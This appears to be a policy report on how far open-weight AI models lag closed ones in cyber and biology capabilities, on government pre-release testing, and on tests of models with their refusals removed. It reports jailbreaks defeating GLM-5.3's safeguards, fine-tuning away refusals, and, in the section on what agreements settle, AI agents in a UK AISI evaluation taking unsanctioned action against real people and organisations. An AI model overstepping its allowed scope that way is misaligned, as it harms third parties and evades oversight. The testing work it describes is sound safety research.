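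AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. It considers the network result the weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model could fix the second problem without changing the weights. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap has narrowed.

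AISI's results help somewhat with the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro. They put the model five months behind on narrow tasks and at least seven months behind on the network. Both figures are well above the two months implied by DeepSeek's own choice of tests, and the second is close to CAISI's eight. The two agencies tested GLM-5.2 on different cyber tasks, and both found that Opus 4.6 was the closest match.

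AISI also found that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. An attacker who can afford one run with a closed model could afford about 70 with V4 Pro, each against a different company, and a weaker model may be good enough if some of the targets are badly defended. This price advantage is recent. In 2025 NIST reported that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

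Two features of AISI's work bias the results in opposite directions. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But the simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Success there is therefore much weaker evidence about attacks on a bank than about attacks on small, neglected networks.

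### Why the lags differ

The research organisation Epoch AI also tracks the lag, using indexes that combine many results into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models since January 2026 trailed closed models by an average of four months in general ability, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. For cyber skills, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 and the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

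| Who measured | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, nine benchmarks | 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, simulated network | at least 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated network | just under 7 |
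| Edwards and Emberson | Best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro weights five fields equally, so cyber counts for a fifth of it, as does abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro was weak. AISI measured only cyber. The comparison groups also differ. CAISI compares American models with Chinese models, while Epoch compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country.

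The lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on when it is measured, because closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI recorded one of the largest jumps it had seen. It warns that its July figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump. The lag measures how long ago closed models had the capabilities that open-weight models have now. An official who uses it as a forecast is assuming that open-weight models will take as long to match the next advance as they took to match the last one.

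Even a correct estimate of the lag in months can mislead, because the gap in ability it represents depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model four months behind can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about a third as long. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months shrinks.

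For planning, the safest figure to use is the shortest credible estimate of the time until a model with the dangerous ability in question is published, because overestimating that time is worse than underestimating it. A government that plans for four months and has seven will have hurried unnecessarily, but one that plans for eight and has four will still be preparing when the model is published.

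### Tests since August 2026

GLM-5.3 was a test of such forecasts. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If Z.ai kept to its timetable, the weights had by then been public for nearly three weeks, about as long as GLM-5.2's had been when CAISI published its assessment of that model.

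Japan has also begun to publish such tests. On 30 October, its AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). With a third government doing its own tests, the findings are harder to dismiss as a product of American rivalry with China.

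Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in that comparison. Still, the result for GLM-5.3 is not surprising, because CAISI had already seen its predecessor, GLM-5.2, build attacks without a single refusal.

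It is less clear how far behind GLM-5.3 was. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cyber. Yet Barry's figure of six to seven months would put the same model at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both findings could be true if GLM-5.3 is especially strong at building attacks and weaker at other cyber tasks. In that case, the committees' warning would apply to building attacks but not to cyber in general.

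Closed models have meanwhile advanced again. AISI has built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The result answers some of the objections to The Last Ones, at least for closed models. Governments also now have a clear event to watch for, the first open-weight model to solve Zero Energy. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by as much as they did over the past year, that would happen between spring and summer 2027.

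### Biology and actual use

The public tests cover biology much less well than cyber. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and found that it answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right, so confident but wrong instructions could score as high as correct ones. The general science benchmarks do check for right answers, but only to exam questions, and a model that answers those correctly may not be able to help an untrained person through a laboratory procedure. NTIA's example of a weapons threshold depends on how much expertise a person needs with a model's help, and these tests provide almost no evidence about that. Governments may have better results that they keep secret, since a detailed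 account of what a model gets right about pathogens could help an attacker.

CAISI's closest evidence of actual use is a count of downloads. It found that a month after Kimi K2 Thinking's release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, so the model that does best on the tests is not necessarily the one most people have.

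## Government access to models before the weights are published

In June 2026 the US government effectively took two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing export controls on them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same controls would have achieved much less, because people who had downloaded the files could have kept using them.

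CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had published it. The results could warn defenders, but they came too late to affect the decision to publish. If testing finds a problem before publication, the developer can still delay the release, keep the model closed, or give software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find. A government usually needs the developer's cooperation to test a model this early.

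### What an agreement has to settle

Governments and developers first have to choose which version of the model the testers get. Developers often change a model until shortly before release, so results from an early version may not describe the version people download. At a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

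Waiting for the final version of an open-weight model makes it too late for some safeguards that have to be added during training, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A developer that learns of a danger two weeks before publication can hardly filter its data and retrain the model. Testing an early version as well as the final one would help, but it takes more time for everyone involved.

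Testers also need enough time. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the weights came out. With the 30 days the US now asks for, an assessment of that size would leave about a week to act on the results.

Governments also have to choose whether to test a model with its safeguards in place. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing such a version shows the most a closed model could do if its protections failed, whereas for an open-weight model, that version is closer to what users can be expected to have.

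If an agreement only lets testers send requests to the developer's server, they cannot measure what fine-tuning could add to the model's capabilities, for instance by training it on a collection of working attack code. To measure that, testers need either the weights or a service through which they can fine-tune the model. Some developers run such tests themselves. NIST's announcement does not mention fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether CAISI can run them.

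Much of the negotiation is about confidentiality. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients, mentions trade secrets, how weights are handled and who receives them. A company that plans to publish its weights next month has less to lose from theft than one that plans to keep them private, but a leak during the review would release the model before anyone had decided whether that was safe.

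Developers must also trust testers to contain the model. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed how it secures its tests.

Finally, somebody has to decide who sees the results. If only the developer and a few officials see them, banks and hospitals will not know which risks to prepare for. A detailed public warning would help them, but attackers would also learn which model to wait for. The usual compromise is to brief a limited group of defenders privately.

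### The US agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The companies agreed to provide models that had few or no safeguards, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. In April 2024, the US and British institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of the year, they had published results from joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

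On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release, allow work in classified environments, and build on earlier partnerships that the two sides had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. NIST did not list the models, so outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, were open-weight models tested before publication.

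Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. It draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI can therefore ask a biologist whether a model's answer about a virus is correct. Its published test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether such answers were correct.

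All five companies are best known for closed models. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, and Meta both attended the August meeting at the White House, but NIST's announcement names neither. OpenAI has also published weights, and its agreement may cover those models. Still, the known agreements mostly cover models that their developers could withdraw if a test after release revealed a problem.

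### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a second, more secretive route. National security agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The government may share that access with "trusted partners" it chooses, so that they can protect critical infrastructure. WilmerHale stresses that all of this is voluntary. The order creates no licence, compulsory test or veto, and the developer decides when to release the model.

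The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework for putting this into practice. They showed it to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios reported that officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and that the models would stay in high-security storage during it, with detailed logs of who used them. It was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify. This matters to AISI, whose joint tests with its US counterpart in 2024 depended on both institutes having the model.

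The framework applies only to closed models. According to Axios, it also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. An American developer can still ask CAISI to test an open-weight model before publication, but the framework does not invite developers to do so.

### The case for leaving out open models, and the case against

The simplest defence of the exclusion is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has no power over their developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. This explains why the framework could not have reached the developers of those models, Moonshot and Alibaba, but not why it leaves out the American companies Nvidia and Meta.

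A better argument for the exemption is that open models do not yet match the capabilities of the top American ones, as reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If open-weight models trail by several months, the government will already have tested closed models with the same abilities and can use those results to prepare. But it will not learn from them which open-weight model has caught up, or when its developer plans to publish the weights.

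Early government access could also affect competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. A month's wait hurts a small developer more than it hurts Google, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* warned that compulsory testing could help large companies hold back open-source rivals. This concern is weaker because the framework is voluntary, although companies may find it awkward to decline.

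Critics doubt that the exclusion will help American developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks it could help Chinese open-source companies. He may be right, but the effect is probably small because the framework's demands on everyone are so light.

The more serious objection is that the framework covers only models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities. This standard is relative and rises with every new closed model. Suppose a closed model can break into a hospital's network in April, and an open-weight model can do the same in September. By September the ability is no longer state of the art, yet the open-weight model is the more dangerous of the two because nobody can monitor or withdraw it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for understanding the risk of Chinese systems "in absolute terms", based on what they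 can do and not only on how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026). The same reasoning applies to American open-weight models, most of which would fall outside the definition even if the White House deleted the exclusion.

### Whether the exclusion still holds

Officials treated the exclusion as provisional from the start. At the August meeting they told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports, added that an exempt model might face review later if it made a breakthrough in capabilities. But that review could come after the weights are published, when it can no longer change much.

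The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There has been no public sign since then that the White House has included open models. They are probably still excluded, but the White House could have added them without announcing it, and nobody outside the process can check.

The secrecy makes it hard for developers even to volunteer. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot know what the reviewers look for or plan a release schedule around it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction seems sensible,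 since publishing the procedure would not reveal the test questions.

Responsibility for testing has moved closer to the White House. CAISI is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations. In October the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. If more of the testing becomes classified, the government may know more about unreleased models while the public learns less.

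### Kimi K3

The best public example of government testing before a model's weights were published is UK AISI and CAISI's work on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This two-stage release allowed UK AISI and CAISI to test the model and publish joint results on 23 July, without any agreement with Moonshot as far as the published account shows.

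On ExploitBench, one of the two cyber tests, which consists of 41 browser flaws, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 might still succeed occasionally, because a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each task would fail all 41 in about one in twenty runs of the full test.

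On The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The step counts therefore understate how far K3 is behind those American models.

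K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. That run raises the average, so the other nine must have stopped at about step 15. Two closed models had completed the attack in six and seven of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to measure K3's reliability, since one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the true rate were 10 percent, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

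The agencies wrote that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selective set of cyber tests, but did not say what the obstacle was. CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which made the margin of error wider than for any other model in the comparison. When CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2, it also tested how the model responded to sensitive biological questions, jailbreaks, and hostile instructions hidden in material given to an agent. The K3 assessment reports no such tests. Testing through a hosted service also could not show how K3 would behave after someone changed its weights, unless the host offered fine-tuning.

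The early results were good evidence that K3 was stronger at hacking than any open-weight model the agencies had compared it with, but well short of the best closed models. They gave defenders a few days' notice of this. The agencies would have to wait for the weights to answer almost all other questions about K3.

Moonshot did publish K3's weights. AISI had said in July that it would then test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would have included its 70 narrow cyber tasks. AISI's list of posts showed no such test as of late November, and NIST's news pages show only the July assessment. The agencies updated that assessment on 12 August, but it still describes the weights as forthcoming and the results as preliminary. Their public findings on K3 therefore still come from a week's work on a hosted copy. The agencies may have run further tests without publishing the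 results, or moved on to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced only weeks after K3.

### Developers in China and Europe

CAISI has tested other Chinese models without early access. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it later that month. No Chinese developer has a public agreement to give American or British testers a model before its release. An American scheme also offers these companies little in return. A person familiar with the August discussions told Axios that companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

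Chinese developers sometimes delay publishing a model's weights for their own reasons, as Moonshot did with K3 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If the model is available as a hosted service in the meantime, foreign governments can test it without asking the developer. They can run only the tests the service allows, and the developer decides how long they have before the weights are published and can record every request they send. A longer gap between the hosted release and the publication of the weights would help testers even if the developer promised them nothing else.

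Governments could also test models faster after publication. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation and commentary. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. CAISI and AISI needed up to a week for two tests of K3, so 72 hours would allow only a small set of automated tests. A company could use the results to decide whether to install the model. But the tests would come too late to influence the release and would probably miss any danger that takes weeks of careful prompting to bring out.

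China's government is much better placed to see these models early. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and he infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have reached that view without testing whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so foreign governments should not treat Beijing's inaction as evidence that the models passed such tests.

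China's rules are most developed for AI services hosted inside the country, especially for political censorship and monitoring. Webster thinks this is one reason officials tolerate open weights. A dissident who ran a model privately would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change the policy. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability", which Webster reads as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance them.

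Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) said in July that a regulatory shift in China might be imminent. In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security noted that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would slow the spread of new Chinese weights, but it would also leave foreign testers with fewer models to test and less warning of what Chinese models can do.

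Much less is public about early access to European open-weight models. AISI has announced partnerships with Microsoft and with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, and it also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither AISI's list of posts nor NIST's May announcement lists a similar arrangement with Mistral AI. WilmerHale describes the EU's rules as considerably more prescriptive than the American order, so European officials may be able to demand information that CAISI has to request, a power that is most useful before the weights are published.

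## Independent tests of modified models and of help given to novices

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, with its refusals in place, but a criminal can use a version without them. Evaluators outside government have tested models after removing their refusals or training them in harmful skills. They have also measured whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. Universities and non-profits did some of this research, but developers did much of it, usually because they wanted to publish a model.

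### Testing the model an attacker would have

An evaluator who removes a model's refusals can test for knowledge that the model already has but refuses to provide. Training the model further in a dangerous field shows what capabilities a skilled attacker could add, but it takes far more money and expertise. Casper and colleagues, who set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, consider tests of modified models necessary because they think developers can at best make safeguards difficult to remove.

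Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b sometimes answered a hacking problem with general advice instead of attempting it. Meta thinks this may partly explain why the model solved none of the hardest problems in one test. A copy modified not to refuse might have solved some of them.

Tests of willingness alone have the opposite weakness, because a model that will answer a terrorist's questions may give wrong or useless answers. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot test of terrorist misuse that found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models. The test was run by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley founded.

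### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI set the precedent for testing both how often a modified model refuses requests and how capable it is before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained three copies of the model as such an attacker might: one until it almost never refused, and the other two to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, respectively.

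They compared these copies with OpenAI's closed o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology copy scored higher than human experts. But the biology copy did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

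The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model had not refused the hacking tasks, and neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could break through the simulated networks without hints.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions stayed below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, commented on the study, but OpenAI itself decided to publish.

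The finding that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could do is fairly robust. Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the extra training, so the comparison favoured gpt-oss and probably overstated how much it added. Their finding about the model's absolute ability is less secure, because they used small training sets and simple tools, and a patient attacker might achieve more with the model.

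### Tests of newer models

Not all later developers have gone as far. Meta left tests of malicious fine-tuning out of its May 2026 report because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This reasoning is weak for an open-weight model, because a non-expert can download a copy that an expert has modified. Meta said it intended to explore such tests in future.

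Thinking Machines, an American developer, tested modified versions of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it released in July 2026. It trained Inkling and a smaller sister model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the modified models gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The paper does not give their scores, and the training it describes was meant to make the models comply, not to make them more skilled in the dangerous fields.

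Another American developer, Reflection AI, published the broadest comparison in biology. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the results of SecureBio's tests for 13 open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 percent on practical questions about dangerous human pathogens, where 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert.

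These results are for unmodified models, but refusals lowered some of the scores very little. On a test of advanced biology, Beam's score rises only from 37.9 to 39.8 percent when its refusals are excluded. Most of the models also often answered dangerous requests without modification. Beam refused 65 percent of 398 high-risk biology prompts, but ten of the 13 models refused 36 percent or less. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

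Reflection AI also had outside security companies test Beam. Gray Swan used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario to persuade Beam to help. It succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most scenarios in other fields. Irregular found that Beam completed 43 to 60 percent of individual hacking tasks, depending on the type, and none of the long operations. It concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially change the cyber threat, but anyone can retrain the model, and the conclusion may not hold for retrained versions.

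OpenAI, Meta, Thinking Machines and Reflection all concluded that their models added little to the risk from existing open-weight models. But those existing models improved between assessments. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, and Reflection compared Beam with the much stronger Kimi K3. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

Testing modified models also shows whether removing dangerous material from the training data has worked. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and found no clear effect on what the model could do. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks, and they suspect that the results depend on the details of the method. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that, in models trained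 on DNA and protein sequences, common techniques could recover harmful knowledge that developers had tried to keep out. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore not enough, without a test, to show that the filtering worked.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

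The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless, unconnected materials so nobody could make anything dangerous. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked in the four main tasks, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

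Because only nine people finished, the main result is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

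Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but AI models in mid-2025 did not make novices capable virologists.

The participants' experience suggests why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though newer models may make fewer of those mistakes. The trial probably made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and buy the materials. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could practise for months.

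Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial, in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total.

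The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help. Dismissing the score of 56 as an outlier also seems unwise, since a government worried about rare attackers needs to know whether one novice in ten can get that far. Ten people in each group is too few to tell.

### When results for closed models apply to open ones

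Hong and colleagues tested closed models, but their result should also apply roughly to open-weight models of the same ability. In this case, an open-weight model caught up with almost no delay. Participants could use o3, and by August 2025 OpenAI had found that its modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Someone with a similarly modified copy could probably have got nearly as much help as the AI group in the trial. It might have helped a little less because gpt-oss cannot read images, which 60 percent of that group uploaded.

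Evidence that a closed model is dangerous applies to open-weight models more reliably than evidence that it is safe. If a trial shows that a closed model helps novices, an open-weight model probably will too once it is equally capable. A finding of no help applies only to models no more capable than those tested. Open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025, so the result from Hong and colleagues offers little reassurance about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

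SecureBio's biology tests help identify which closed model an open-weight model now resembles in that field. SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Reflection later used three of the same tests. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Score that beats a typical expert | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | 64.7 | 61.0 (Beam) |
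| General molecular biology | 33 | 56.2 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14 | 53.2 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

The best open-weight models in November were thus close to a leading closed model from seven months earlier. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the tests and may have used different versions of the questions. Still, it suggests that a novice trial with GPT-5.5 would be better evidence about today's open-weight models than the 2025 trial is.

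However, models with equal exam scores may not give equal help. An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model for one task or connect it to specialised tools, and may then get more help than anyone in the trial did. A trial of a closed model that refuses most questions would also provide little evidence about an open-weight model without refusals. SecureBio found, for example, that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the pathogen questions.

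### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Developers pay for much of the outside testing. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan's work and used Irregular as a supplier. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tested whether it would help with weapons and cyberattacks. A testing company that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and the developer usually decides how much of the results to publish.

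The trial by Hong and colleagues was more independent of any single developer. It was funded by two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, and by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but funders had no authority over the trial's design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder for anyone to hide an unwelcome result.

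Outside evaluators of closed models depend on the access a developer allows. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week, with the biological content filters switched off. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model, but they did not systematically test whether jailbreaks would defeat its safeguards.

Nobody needs permission to test a published model, but running one can be expensive. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or eight newer ones, as the hardware for the full version, and eight H200s for a compressed version. Training a modified version takes more hardware. Tse and colleagues expect this cost to confine malicious fine-tuning of the largest models to well-resourced groups. The cost also keeps many independent evaluators from finding out what such groups could achieve.

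Smaller evaluators therefore often rent access to hosted models. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on its developer's own service and on another company's copy of the official weights. The first setup had a filter and used the model's step-by-step reasoning, while the second had neither. If the two gave different answers, it would be hard to tell which difference was responsible.

As a result, there is little public evidence about what a skilled attacker could do by modifying the best Chinese models. FAR.AI fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 for its February 2025 study *Illusory Safety*, but DeepSeek has since released much stronger models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models but did not retrain the Chinese models. A government with enough computing power could retrain them itself.

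The public can rarely tell whether governments see the results that evaluators withhold. Governments do have contacts with these evaluators. AISI staff helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues, and both AISI and CAISI worked with Gray Swan on a public contest to find attacks on AI agents. But these projects are not evidence that evaluators share confidential findings about open-weight models with governments.

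### What evaluators hold back

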